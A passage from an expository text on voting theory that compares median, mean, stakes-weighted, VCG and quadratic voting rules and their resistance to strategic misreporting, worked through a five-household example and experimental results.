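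People who prefer 4.9 even with plain distances aren't relying on the total. At 0, the 49 lose 10 each and the others lose nothing, while at 4.9 everyone loses about 5. The reason to prefer 4.9 is that members share the loss more equally, and neither rule takes equality of loss into account.

Another reason to prefer an average is procedural. The forum post *Democracy beyond majoritarianism* recommends averaging for some parliamentary decisions because it gives every member some power. When the payment is the mean, any member who moves from 0 to 10 raises it by 0.1, whichever camp is larger. Under the median rule, the payment would still have been 0 if all 49 had wanted 1 instead of 10.

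### A minority that loses every vote

One reply to the intensity problem is that members who lose one vote can hope to win the next. Hyland sets out a probabilistic version of this reply. The winners of a majority vote outnumber the losers, so a randomly chosen member is more likely to win than lose. Over a long series of votes, everyone should therefore win more often than not, including on the votes that matter most to them.

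The argument needs many votes, and Hyland suggests more than 1,000. There may never be that many big decisions. The votes must also be independent, and they are not if, for instance, an early vote takes away the losers' right to vote in later ones. Above all, the members who agree on one question must not be the same people who agree on the next. Hyland imagines a community of Reds and Blues in which each group always votes together. If there are 60 Reds and 40 Blues, the Blues lose every time.

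Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, quote a distinction between majority decisiveness, in which some majority can always get its way, and the tyranny of a permanent majority. Majority decisiveness is less threatening because the people in the majority can change.

Northern Ireland is the usual real-world example. *Democracy is for everybody not just a majority* (2026), from the Irish think tank TASC, describes the 1973 Border Poll, in which 98.9 percent of votes went to the Unionist side because Nationalists abstained. In 1998 the peace process replaced majority voting with power-sharing, although voters approved the change by majority vote.

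The political theorist Brian Barry argued that the Blues have equal power. Power is the potential to affect a decision, and each Blue has as much of it as each Red; there are simply fewer Blues. Other theorists regard a permanent minority as effectively disenfranchised. Hyland tries to resolve this disagreement with a distinction from Jack Lively's *Democracy* (1975). Members have prospective equality if the procedure gives all of them the same opportunity beforehand. They have retrospective equality if, after the decision, everyone's vote has contributed equally to it. A lottery that lets one randomly chosen member decide provides complete prospective equality and no retrospective equality. The Blues have prospective equality but never retrospective equality.

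No rule can guarantee retrospective equality when people disagree. Requiring unanimity seems to, but then a single dissenter can block everyone else.

The total-gain rule doesn't help the Blues either, unless they have more at stake. Suppose each of ten decisions is worth 1 to every member of the winning side. If the Reds win all ten, the total is 600. If the groups take turns, with the Reds winning six and the Blues four, the total is 520, so the total-gain rule gives the Reds every decision. A Blue victory raises the total only when it is worth more than 1.5 times as much to each Blue as a Red victory is to each Red. The case for taking turns must rest on fairness between the groups, as the case for power-sharing does.

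### Extreme, costly and prejudiced wishes

Unlike majority rule, the total-gain rule has the weakness that a few people with very strong wishes can outweigh everybody else. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a "utility monster" who gains more from every sacrifice than others lose by making it, so the total-gain rule would give the monster everything. No such creature exists, but the household at 13 was a mild version, since its gain of 40 outweighed the losses of three others.

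A wish that is merely expensive is less of a problem, because the sum already counts what other people lose by granting it. If 100 members must each give up 1 unit to build an observatory for one astronomer, the astronomer has to gain more than 100. It's more troubling if people have made themselves hard to please. In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described someone who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes and is then unhappy without them. Dworkin was arguing against the idea that a society should make everyone equally well off, but the example also applies here. Someone who has learned to be miserable with a payment below 13 has a larger loss than before, and it's hard to see why that should give them a stronger claim.

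Prejudice can distort either rule, but majority rule is vulnerable to mild prejudice that many people share, while the total-gain rule is vulnerable to intense prejudice held by a few. Suppose ten residents of a town of 100 want to open a temple, which would be worth 8 to each of them. Five other residents, who would never see it, hate the idea so much that they would lose 20 each, and the rest don't care. The total is 80 − 100 = −20, so the total-gain rule forbids the temple, while a majority of those with a preference would allow it. If instead nobody hates the idea but 60 residents mildly dislike it and would lose 0.5 each, the total is 80 − 30 = +50, so the total-gain rule allows the temple, while the majority votes it down.

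In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin proposed to deal with this by distinguishing personal preferences, about what one will have oneself, from external preferences, about what other people should have. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their wishes is a kind of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from an admirer's preference as well as their own. If we leave out external preferences in the temple example, only the worshippers' gains remain.

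The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that this isn't double counting, because the swimmer and the admirer are two people and counting both preferences counts each person once. Leaving out external preferences also removes a parent's wish for a child's happiness or a taxpayer's wish to help the homeless. As Dworkin admitted, personal and external preferences are often impossible to separate. Someone who wants to live only among people like themselves has a personal preference that rests on an external one. Dworkin concluded that voting could not filter out external preferences, so people need rights that protect them from decisions in which prejudice is likely to tip the balance, whether those decisions follow the majority or the total.

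### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would bring intensity into the procedure itself, on the principle that "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much their interests depend on the decision, and strong feelings alone don't create one. The five residents who hate the temple would therefore have little or no power over the decision.

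The principle also determines who should vote. People with no stake in a decision get no power over it, so a town should decide about its own streets. When only one person has a stake, as in what to believe or where to live, that person should decide alone. On this view, individual rights and democracy follow from the same principle, and a majority that tells someone what to believe violates both.

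Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that weighting each person's vote in proportion to their stake is fair because it gives people more control over the decisions that matter most in their lives. They also defend its outcomes, since a vote weighted this way picks the proposal with the larger total gain. They reject John Stuart Mill's different proposal, to give educated people extra votes, because knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to represent other people's interests.

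Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if we knew everyone's stakes, we could still need a vote to work out the best decision, because we often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which way they lean. The residents of a street have a lot at stake in a plan to close it to cars, but some may want quiet and others may need to park.

Another worry is that rich people would get more votes because they have more property. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend a similar principle in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*. They answer that a large sum of money isn't necessarily a large interest. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a site on which a poor community's way of life depends. They accept that some rich people would sometimes have more influence than some poor people.

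Angell and Huseby disagree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey about whether stakes should reflect social justice. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow a prioritarian measure, which could help the Blues. Suppose each Red has 100 units and each Blue has 25, and a decision would give every Red 5 more units and take 5 from every Blue. If we measure stakes by the change in the square root of each person's units, the 60 Reds have a combined weight of about 15 and the 40 Blues about 21, so the Blues win.

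Angell and Huseby object that citizens disagree about what justice requires, and that building one answer into the voting weights takes the decision away from them. The objection is serious, and it applies to any official measure of stakes, including their own, which needs a moral filter to exclude interests in harming others. They also argue that a prioritarian measure would give a slightly disadvantaged person who is barely affected more weight than a well-off person whose life plans are at risk, but the formula doesn't do that. If one person would fall from 100 to 64 and another from 81 to 80, their weights are 2 and about 0.06.

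Equal votes sometimes produce roughly proportional results without any official measure of people's stakes, because people with little at stake often don't vote. In an example from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a minority of 40 percent with a lot at stake faces a majority of 60 percent with little at stake. If everyone in the minority votes, they win if fewer than two thirds of the majority turn out. But people also stay away for reasons unrelated to their stakes, and children and future generations can't vote.

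## Why the median withstands misreporting and the average does not

If votes were weighted by stakes, members would have a reason to overstate their stakes. They may also have a reason to misreport their positions. A household that wants a payment of 4 can say that it wants 30, and nobody can check. Whether the lie helps depends on the rule. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median rule is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, but averaging isn't. According to *Voting on multiple issues* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2019), the English statistician Francis Galton noticed the problem with averages in 1907 and recommended the median instead.

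### What one report can do to a median

The five households want payments of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13. Suppose the household that wants 4 considers lying while the others report 0, 1, 2 and 13. The two middle reports among those four are 1 and 2. If the household reports more than 2, the median of all five is 2. If it reports less than 1, the median is 1. If it reports a number from 1 to 2, that number is the median. So it can bring about any payment from 1 to 2, but no other. The best of these for the household is 2, which it gets by telling the truth.

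The same reasoning applies to every member of any group with an odd number of members. The other members' reports always have two middle values. A member whose position lies between them gets that position by reporting it. A member whose position is above both gets the upper value by reporting honestly, and this is the best outcome the member can get because preferences are single-peaked. A member below both gets the lower value, which is best for the same reason. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so a member needn't guess what they will report.

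Groups can't profit by misreporting either, if every participant has to gain. To push the payment above 2, at least three households must report more than 2. Only two households want more than 2, so one that wants 0, 1 or 2 would have to join them, and it would be worse off.

Under a strategy-proof rule, no household can gain by misreporting, but households may still misreport. The household at 4 can report 30 without changing the outcome. If all five households reported 20, the median would be 20, and no single household could change it, although all of them would prefer 13.

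### What one report can do to an average

Under averaging, each household moves the payment by a fifth of any change in its report. If every household reports honestly, the average is 4. If the household at 13 reports 30 instead, the average rises to 7.4. The household at 4 now faces a payment well above what it wants, so it reports 0, lowering the average to 6.6. The households at 1 and 2 also report 0, and the average falls to 6.

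If reports must be from 0 to 30, the process stops there, because the four households that want less than 6 already report 0 and the fifth, which wants more, already reports 30. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no member can gain by changing only their own report.

The outcome depends on the highest report that the rules allow, as the table shows. Reports are in order of position.

| Highest report allowed | Equilibrium reports | Outcome |
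|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 15 | 4 |
| 30 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 6 |
| 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 65 | 13 |

With a limit of 100, the household at 13 gets exactly the payment it wants without having to report the maximum. The other four can't pull the average back down because they can't report less than 0. If losses are squared distances, the average loss at a payment of 6 is the same as at the median, so with a limit of 30, using the average to try to reach the total-gain choice does no better than using the median. At a payment of 13, the average loss is 103.

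Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, give a formula for the equilibrium. With n members and reports limited to between 0 and M, the outcome is the median of the n true positions and the n − 1 values M/n, 2M/n, …, (n − 1)M/n. These extra values are called *phantom positions* because they enter the median as if additional members held them. With a limit of 30, the phantoms for the five households are 6, 12, 18 and 24. The nine numbers in order are 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 12, 13, 18 and 24, and the middle one is 6. With a limit of 100, the phantoms are 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the middle number is 13.

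To see why the formula works, suppose k members want more than the equilibrium outcome. They all report M, and everyone who wants less reports 0. There are two cases.

1. Nobody's position is exactly at the outcome. The outcome is then kM/n, which is itself a phantom. Above it are k positions and n − 1 − k phantoms, which makes n − 1 numbers. Below it are n − k positions and k − 1 phantoms, which is also n − 1.
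2. One member's position is exactly at the outcome. That member chooses whatever report brings the average there, so the outcome lies between kM/n and (k + 1)M/n. Above it are k positions and n − 1 − k phantoms, and below it are n − 1 − k positions and k phantoms. Again there are n − 1 numbers on each side.

There is only one equilibrium outcome, because a higher outcome would leave fewer members wanting more, and fewer high reports can't produce a higher average.

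### How bad is exaggeration?

Averaging does better in some other communities than in the household example, where one position is far from the others. In the community where 51 members want a payment of 0 and 49 want 10, nobody can exaggerate if reports must lie between 0 and 10, because everyone is already at an end of the scale. The outcome is the average of their true preferences, 4.9. But if reports can go as high as 20, the 49 all report 20 and the payment rises to 9.8.

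Renault and Trannoy work out how far exaggeration can move the result in large communities. Suppose positions lie between 0 and 1 and the equilibrium outcome is y. Members who want more than y all report 1 and the rest report 0, so the share who want more must equal y. Their positions lie between y and 1, and everyone else's lie between 0 and y, so the honest average is between y × y and y + (1 − y)y. If the honest average is 0.5, y is between about 0.29 and 0.71, so exaggeration shifts the result by at most 0.21. The median could be anywhere from 0 to 1 in a community with the same average.

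When the honest average lies between a quarter and three quarters of the scale, average voting always has a narrower range of possible results than the median. Nearer the ends, neither rule is clearly closer to the honest average. Suppose 60 percent of members have positions spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the other 40 percent are at 0.4. The honest average is 0.28, the median is 0.33 and average voting gives 0.4. Average voting gives a higher result here because members who want more than the average have far more room to exaggerate than those who want less.

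Some tax systems already use an average. French firms pay a training tax but choose which schools or courses receive it, so each school's share is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by the tax each pays. Firms may divide the money among as many institutions as they like, but most, especially the small ones, give it all to one, the kind of extreme vote the theory predicts.

*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy 2003) defends average voting on the ground that it gives a minority some influence. Suppose every member of the minority wants more than the median voter does. On a scale from 0 to 1, switching from the median to average voting moves the outcome towards the middle of that group if its share of the total weight is larger than the median position. For example, a group with 30 percent of the weight benefits when the median is 0.1. The group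 may gain too much, which is a reason to limit the highest report, as Spain and Italy do when they let taxpayers direct only a small part of their income tax to a church.

The average and the median also differ in how opposing opinions cancel out. If one household raises its position by 1 and another lowers its position by 1, the average stays the same. Renault and Trannoy prove that, when members have equal weight, only the average has this property among rules that adopt any position everyone shares. The median stays the same when two new households join, one wanting the lowest possible payment and the other the highest. With newcomers at 0 and 30, the median of the household fund is still 2, but the honest average rises from 4 to about 7.1. No rule that adopts a shared position can have both properties.

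### Every strategy-proof rule is a median with phantoms

The phantoms in average voting come from the members' strategies. A community could instead write them into its rule, ask for honest positions and take the median of positions and phantoms. With phantoms at 6, 12, 18 and 24, the households would set the fund at 6, as they would under average voting with a limit of 30, but nobody would have to exaggerate. Phantoms are like additional reports that a member can't change, so the argument for the ordinary median still applies.

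Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules in which members with single-peaked preferences report only their positions. He proved that if such a rule is strategy-proof, treats members alike and never picks an option that everyone likes less than another, it must choose the median of the n members' positions and n − 1 fixed phantoms.

1. Hold everyone else's reports fixed and look at the outcomes that one member can bring about. This range has no gaps. If the member could get 3 or 7 but nothing in between, a member at 5 who minds shortfalls more would want 7, and a member at 5 who minds excess more would want 3. Both report 5, so the rule gives them the same outcome, and one of them would gain by lying.
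2. The member must get the best outcome in the range, or lying would pay. The outcome is therefore the member's own position if it is in the range, and otherwise the nearer end.
3. The two ends of the range are what the rule picks when this member reports the bottom or the top of the scale. To find those two outcomes, repeat the first two steps with the next member, and so on. In the end, everything depends on what the rule does when every member is at the bottom or the top.
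4. Since the rule treats members alike, only the number of members at the top matters. If it is 0 or n, everyone agrees and the rule must follow them. That leaves n − 1 cases, and the rule's choices in those cases are the phantoms.

Each phantom is therefore the outcome when the community splits in a particular way between the two extremes. For the five households, the first phantom is the payment if one household wants the maximum, M, and four want nothing, the second is the payment if two want the maximum, and so on. The ordinary median has phantoms at 0, 0, M and M. Evenly spaced phantoms are at M/5, 2M/5, 3M/5 and 4M/5, which are the averages of honest reports in those four cases. If all the phantoms are at 0, the lowest position is always chosen. If all four are at 4, the fund stays at 4 unless every household wants less or every household wants more. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach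 to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves versions of the theorem for any set of points on a line, including a short list of options.

### What honesty costs a utilitarian

Moulin assumed that members report only their positions. *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) shows that a strategy-proof rule gains nothing by asking for more information, such as how much each member minds being away from their position. In that model, members choose among a fixed list of options along a line, and the rule doesn't use chance. If every option can win under some combination of reports, any strategy-proof rule must ignore everything except the members' favourite options.

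Elections have the same problem. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, prove that a strategy-proof rule that almost always produces a clear winner can use only the order in which voters rank the candidates. In range voting, voters grade candidates from 1 to 10 and the highest total wins. A voter who thinks two candidates deserve 8 and 7 does better to give them 10 and 1. The total-gain rule depends on how strongly members prefer one option to another, so a community can't apply it directly to what members say unless exaggerating requires them to give up something, such as money or votes on other issues.

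Phantoms can make up some of the loss. Suppose a utilitarian planner knows from experience how positions are usually spread, and losses are squared distances. Consider a step from one option to the next higher one, and let x be the midpoint between them. The step increases the total gain if the average position is above x. The planner sees how many members are above x but can't trust anyone to say by how much. If members above x usually average C, members below x usually average c, and a share s of the community is above x, the best estimate of the average position is sC + (1 − s)c. This is more than x when

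s > (x − c) / (C − c)

The planner should therefore require a different share of support for each step. Gershkov and colleagues prove that, in a large community, this is also how to place the phantoms. The share of phantoms below each step should equal the share of support that the step requires. (With only two options, there is a single step and the phantoms amount to a qualified majority.)

Suppose the planner expects positions like those of the five households. For the step from 2 to 4, x is 3, the households above it average 8.5 and those below it average 1, so the step needs support from 2/7.5 of the households, or about 27 percent. Two of the five support it, which is enough. For the step from 4 to 6, x is 5 and the requirement is about 29 percent, but only one household is in favour. The fund therefore stops at 4, which is the total-gain choice with squared losses. Requiring two supporters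 out of five at every step is the same as placing one phantom at 0 and three at the top of the scale, so the second-highest position is always chosen.

The planner has to fix the phantoms before seeing the reports, because members could otherwise influence them by lying. If the household at 13 wanted 3 instead, the average would be 2, but the rule would choose 3. The phantoms improve the result on average if the forecast is right, but can make it worse if the forecast is wrong.

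If members' positions are evenly spread over the scale, the formula gives evenly spaced phantoms, as in average voting. So if reports must also stay within the range of positions members hold, exaggeration under average voting leads to the same outcome as the best strategy-proof rule for a large community.

### Choosing what to vote on

Gershkov and colleagues (2019) note that phantoms are hard to use in practice because each issue would need its own rule, based on how people feel about that issue and how their positions are spread. They therefore keep simple majority voting and change the questions, as when Ann, Ben and Cora voted on total spending and then on the difference between roads and schools.

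Members still can't gain by misreporting under this procedure if their losses depend only on straight-line distance. The total that a member prefers then doesn't depend on what the group decides about the difference, so each vote is an ordinary median vote on its own line.

The gain comes from symmetry. Suppose that, in a large community, preferred spending on roads and preferred spending on schools follow the same distribution and are independent of each other. For everyone who wants roads to get 4 more than schools, someone else wants the reverse, so the median difference and the mean difference are both zero. The median and the mean can therefore differ only for the total. If the distribution is also log-concave, the procedure achieves at least 88 percent of the highest possible welfare, so the average squared loss is at most about 14 percent above its minimum. For medians on any set of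 issues, the guarantee is only 50 percent, which allows up to twice the minimum loss. The result also gets closer to the best possible as the number of issues grows.

The US Congress made a change of this kind in 1974. It had voted on spending requests one at a time, so the total emerged gradually, and it switched to setting the total first. Supporters expected smaller deficits. Gershkov and colleagues find that the reform could make the budget larger or smaller, even when it makes members better off.

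### Mean and median voting in experiments

Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, ran an early experiment on averaging. Participants voted on the quantity of a public good, and the group got the mean of their votes. The experimenters assigned the preferences, so they could compare each vote with the honest one. According to Renault and Trannoy, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the results fell between the average of honest votes and the equilibrium of strategic voting.

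Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, found more exaggeration. They put 120 people in Karlsruhe into groups of five. Each group divided 100 units of money among three projects, and each participant had an assigned favourite division. Participants earned €2 if the result matched their favourite exactly and about half as much if it was 4 units away in total. Half of the groups used the mean. The others used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100. For each of three sets of favourites, participants played five rounds without knowing the others' favourites and then three rounds knowing them.

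| Share of group results | Mean | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Same as if everyone had been honest | 0% | 13.5% |
| Same as the predicted equilibrium | 2.8% | 13.5% |
| No other division better for some and worse for none | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| Highest possible total payoff | 0% | 13.2% |

Under the mean, participants often voted for extremes when it was easy to see that this would help. They found the best strategy less often when it was harder to work out. Under the scaled median, the participant whose favourite was the median usually reported it honestly. The others often misreported, but mostly in ways that did no harm.

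Scaling makes the median open to manipulation. In one set of favourites, the medians for the three projects were 10, 10 and 60, which scaling turned into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. A participant who wanted 20, 20 and 60 could get that by reporting 35, 35 and 30, because the medians would become 10, 10 and 30, and scaling would double them. This trick is hard to spot, and Puppe and Rollmann report that no participant managed to exploit it.

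The median groups also earned more on average. Puppe and Rollmann chose the favourites so that both rules had the same predicted equilibrium, so the difference came from how people played. But the payment scheme may have helped the median. Payoffs dropped so steeply near each favourite that the division with the highest total payoff was always some participant's favourite, and a median is much more likely than a mean to land exactly on one. With squared losses, the average of the true favourites would have given the highest total payoff.

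People may vote more honestly outside the laboratory. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) ran a field experiment in which people voted on how to divide a sum of money between two real projects, to see whether the mean or the median would attract more voters. They found no significant difference in turnout, and much less strategic voting than in their laboratory experiments.

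### When preferences have more than one peak

The median is strategy-proof only if preferences are single-peaked, and some aren't. The household that will pay for a private school unless the public one is excellent ranks low spending on public schools first, high second and medium last. Suppose five households decide by the median, and this one learns that three of the others will report medium, high and high. If it honestly reports low, the outcome is medium or high, depending on the fifth household. If it reports high, the outcome is certain to be high, which it prefers to medium.

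Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, asks how much a member has to know before lying becomes safe, meaning that it might help and can't hurt. In the example, knowing three reports was enough. Knowing only that two households will report high wouldn't be enough, because the other two might report low. The household would then get low spending, its favourite, by reporting honestly and high spending by lying.

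Under any rule that takes the median of favourites and phantoms, a member must know one more report than the number of phantoms at the bottom of the scale or at the top, whichever is smaller. The ordinary median for five members has two phantoms at each end, so a member must know three reports. If all the phantoms are in the middle, one known report can be enough. Suppose all four phantoms are at medium spending, so that the outcome is medium unless all five households report low or all five report high. Once the private-school household knows that another household will report high, it can't get low spending, and reporting high can only help.

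With an odd number of members, a member needs to know more to be sure of not losing by lying under the ordinary median than under any other choice of phantoms. Yoshimura contrasts this with a 2016 comparison by Arribillaga and Massó, who considered only which preferences can ever give a member a reason to lie. By that standard, the ordinary median is among the most manipulable of these rules, because one voter's report never rules out any outcome. Both findings can hold because many people could sometimes gain from lying under the median, but they would have to know roughly half of the other reports to be sure of not losing.

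Groups need less information than single voters to find a useful lie. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) studies lies that a group can recognize as useful without knowing how anyone else will vote, by comparing the outcomes that are possible if its members report honestly with those that are possible if they lie. Suppose three of the five households rank medium spending last, but two of them want low spending and one wants high. If they report honestly, medium spending could still win. If all three report high, it can't, because three matching reports out of five determine the median.

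Two households couldn't do this, since the other three could always bring about any outcome. In general, with an odd number n of members, the ordinary median protects against groups of up to (n − 1)/2 members. When there are at least four options, no other choice of phantoms protects against larger groups. If there are three or more options and preferences can take any form, the only rules based on favourites that protect against groups of every size are those that let one member decide everything. With single-peaked preferences, the three households' plan could not arise, because nobody ranks the middle of three options last.

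## Voting methods that register strength of preference

A voting method that counts strength of preference has to make voters give something up when they exaggerate. That can be money, influence over other decisions, or the effort of going to vote.

### Paying for the harm to others

Under the pivotal mechanism, each member reports their gain in money, and the community adopts the proposal if the total is positive. A member is *pivotal* if the decision would have gone the other way without their report. Pivotal members pay the combined net loss that the changed decision causes everyone else, and nobody else pays anything. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the idea between 1961 and 1973, so economists call this mechanism and its relatives VCG mechanisms.

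Suppose the five households are deciding whether to raise the fund from 2 to 4, and their gains under squared losses (−12, −8, −4, +4 and +40) are in dollars. The total is +20, so the fund rises. Without the household at 13, the total would be −20, so that household is pivotal and pays $20, leaving it a net gain of $20. The total stays positive if we remove any other household, so no one else pays.

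No household can do better by lying. The household at 13 pays $20 whether it reports a gain of $40 or $4,000. If it reports too little for the change to pass, it saves $20 but misses a gain of $40. The household at 0 could stop the change by reporting a loss of more than $32, but it would then pay $32 to avoid a loss of $12. A member's report affects whether they pay but not how much. Since the payment equals the harm to the others, a member benefits from paying it only when the outcome they prefer has the larger total gain.

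Sharing the $20 equally among the households could give them a reason to misreport. If the household at 2 reported −14 instead of −4, the household at 13 would pay $30, and each share would rise from $4 to $6. But if the money leaves the community, the households as a group end up no better off in this example than if they had kept the fund at 2, because the payment equals the total gain of $20.

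### When better decisions cost too much

In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner ask whether better decisions are worth the payments. In their smallest example, two members decide on a proposal, and each member's gain is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 3.

| Rule | Average total gain | Average payments | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best decision, if gains were public | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pivotal mechanism | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
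| Unanimity | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Under unanimity, the proposal passes only when both members favour it. This happens a quarter of the time, and their combined gain is then 3 on average, so the expected total gain is 3/4. Under the pivotal mechanism, someone pays whenever the two disagree, which is half the time. The member with more at stake wins and pays what the other loses. The smaller of the two stakes averages 1, so the average payment across all cases is 1/2. The mechanism's decisions are worth 1/4 more on average than those under unanimity, which is less than the average payment.

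Drexl and Kleiner prove that a rule can never refund any of the payments if it meets four requirements: no member can gain by misreporting, the decision doesn't depend on which member has which gain, the group never needs outside money, and members may stay out of the process and pay nothing. A refund to a member can't depend on that member's own report, or it would give them a reason to lie. But whatever the others report, the member could send a report that leaves nobody pivotal. For example, if the proposal would pass without them, they could match the largest gain anyone else has reported. Nobody would then pay, so there would be no money for a refund. Since the refund has to be the same whatever the member reports, it must be zero.

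The group therefore has to choose between better decisions and lower payments. If members' gains are independent draws from a distribution with *increasing hazard rates*, the best rule is a vote without payments, possibly with a threshold other than one half. Increasing hazard rates mean, roughly, that very large gains and losses are rare. Among the members who gain at least x, the proportion who gain only just over x never falls as x rises, and the same holds for losses. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions meet this condition.

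A rule that responds to intensity can be thought of as setting a price at which a member can change the decision. Raising the price stops members whose gain doesn't justify the change, but everyone who still changes the decision pays more. With increasing hazard rates, if it is worth raising the price at all, it is worth raising it until nobody would pay. The best price is therefore either zero or prohibitive. Votes do so well because in both cases members only need to say which side they are on.

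The mechanism does better when large gains and losses are common enough that hazard rates fall. It can also do better in a large population if the planner doesn't know which side cares more. Suppose half of a town of 1,000 supports a new dam. The planner doesn't know whether each supporter gains 3 and each opponent loses 1, or each supporter gains 1 and each opponent loses 3. The vote splits evenly in both cases, so no voting threshold can distinguish them. The planner can tell them apart from reported gains and losses at almost no cost, because the total is either +1,000 or −1,000 and no single member can reverse it.

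A group can also improve on voting by excluding one member from the decision and having the others pay that member. With four members and the same range of gains, the best voting rule produces welfare of about 1.13. Welfare rises to about 1.22 if three members use the pivotal mechanism and pay the fourth, whom the group could choose at random.

The economists Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock argued in 1976 that the payments become negligible as the group grows, so they hardly matter in practice. Drexl and Kleiner reply that the best voting rule also approaches the ideal as the group grows, so the mechanism has no automatic advantage in large groups.

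Collusion is a more serious problem, even when the payments are small. If the households at 4 and 13 agree to report gains of 1,000 each, neither is pivotal, because the other's report is enough to carry the proposal, and both get the change they want without paying. The households at 0 and 1 could do the same to block it. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, mention collusion as a problem with these mechanisms, along with the risk that members can't afford the payments.

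A related mechanism from 1979 charges each member an amount equal to the harm their report would cause on average, and gives the money to the other members. It makes the best decision without losing any money, but members have a reason to be honest only if they expect the others to be honest too. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* that the organizer must also know what members believe about each other's gains, and must reset the charges before every decision.

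### Votes at a squared price

In quadratic voting, members buy votes for or against a proposal. Buying v votes costs v² dollars, whatever the decision, and the money goes to the other members. The side with more votes wins.

Suppose a member with a gain of g thinks that each extra vote raises their side's chance of winning by p. An extra vote is worth p × g to them. Once they have v votes, buying slightly more costs 2v dollars per vote. They keep buying until 2v = p × g, so they buy v = p × g / 2 votes. If p is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to gains, and the side with the larger total gain has more votes. The table shows what the five households would do if p were 0.1.

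| Position | Gain | Votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 0.6 against | $0.36 |
| 1 | −8 | 0.4 against | $0.16 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.2 against | $0.04 |
| 4 | +4 | 0.2 for | $0.04 |
| 13 | +40 | 2 for | $4.00 |

The proposal wins by 2.2 votes to 1.2.

If every vote cost the same, members who valued a vote at more than its price would buy as many as they could, and everyone else would buy none. Casella and Turban (2014) studied an ordinary market in which members trade votes for money. Only the voter with the strongest preference on each side wants to buy, and each tries to get enough votes to decide the outcome alone. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, however small the minority is.

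If v votes cost v³ instead, the number of votes bought grows with the square root of the gain. The household at 13 then buys about three times as many votes as the household at 4, instead of ten times as many, and the vote is almost a tie. This matches the rule in Eguia and Xefteris's family that raises each gain to the power of one half. In general, a price of vᵏ for v votes gives the rule with r = 1/(k − 1). Only squaring gives the total-gain rule, and higher powers bring the result closer to majority rule.

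The weak point in this argument is its assumption that p is the same for everyone. This is false for the five households, because one of them buys more votes than the other four together and so faces different odds. Eguia and colleagues prove that the problem disappears in large groups. In their version there can be any number of options, and members can buy votes for or against each one. The option with the most net votes is the most likely to win but isn't certain to. For example, two options with 3 and 1 net votes have chances of 88 and 12 percent. As the group grows, the total number of votes members buy rises without limit and each member's influence shrinks towards zero, so differences in influence vanish too. The chance of choosing the option with the largest total gain approaches 100 percent, and each member's payment approaches zero.

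The proof assumes that members' gains are independent and that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Eguia and colleagues say that their result may not hold in small groups or when members' preferences are correlated, and that coalitions can exploit the mechanism. They consider the mechanism more relevant to groups like the 300,000 firms in the US Chamber of Commerce than to citizens with unequal wealth. They don't recommend it as the main way for democracies to make decisions.

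Wealth matters because members compare the price of a vote with their gain in money. In the town with three projects, the marina was worth $400 to Cora and the clinic was worth $120 to Ann. Cora would therefore buy more than three times as many votes as Ann, although Ann has three times as much welfare at stake.

Collusion works because small purchases cost less per vote. The household at 13 pays $4.00 for its 2 votes. If ten members each bought 0.2 votes on its behalf, the same 2 votes would cost $0.40. Splitting a purchase equally among n people divides its total cost by n. A rich member could therefore pay others to vote, and a well-organized group has an advantage over a scattered one with the same total gain.

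To keep money out of politics, a community can give everyone an equal budget of credits to spend on several issues, where casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a method like this to help decide how to divide $40 million among proposals that would have cost about $120 million.

Casella and Sanchez explain how people would vote if they believed that every extra vote had the same effect. A member with 100 credits who would gain 8 from winning on one issue and 6 from winning on another would cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, using 64 and 36 credits. A member with 100 credits who would gain only 0.8 and 0.6 would cast the same votes. When everyone has the same number of credits, votes therefore show how much a member cares about an issue compared with the other issues on the ballot, but not whether they care more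 than other members do. There is also no full theory of how strategic voters would use credits across several issues.

### Saving votes for what matters most

Storable votes use the same idea without the squared price. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) describes a committee that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each member has a fixed number of votes and chooses how many to cast on each decision, so casting more on one leaves fewer for the others.

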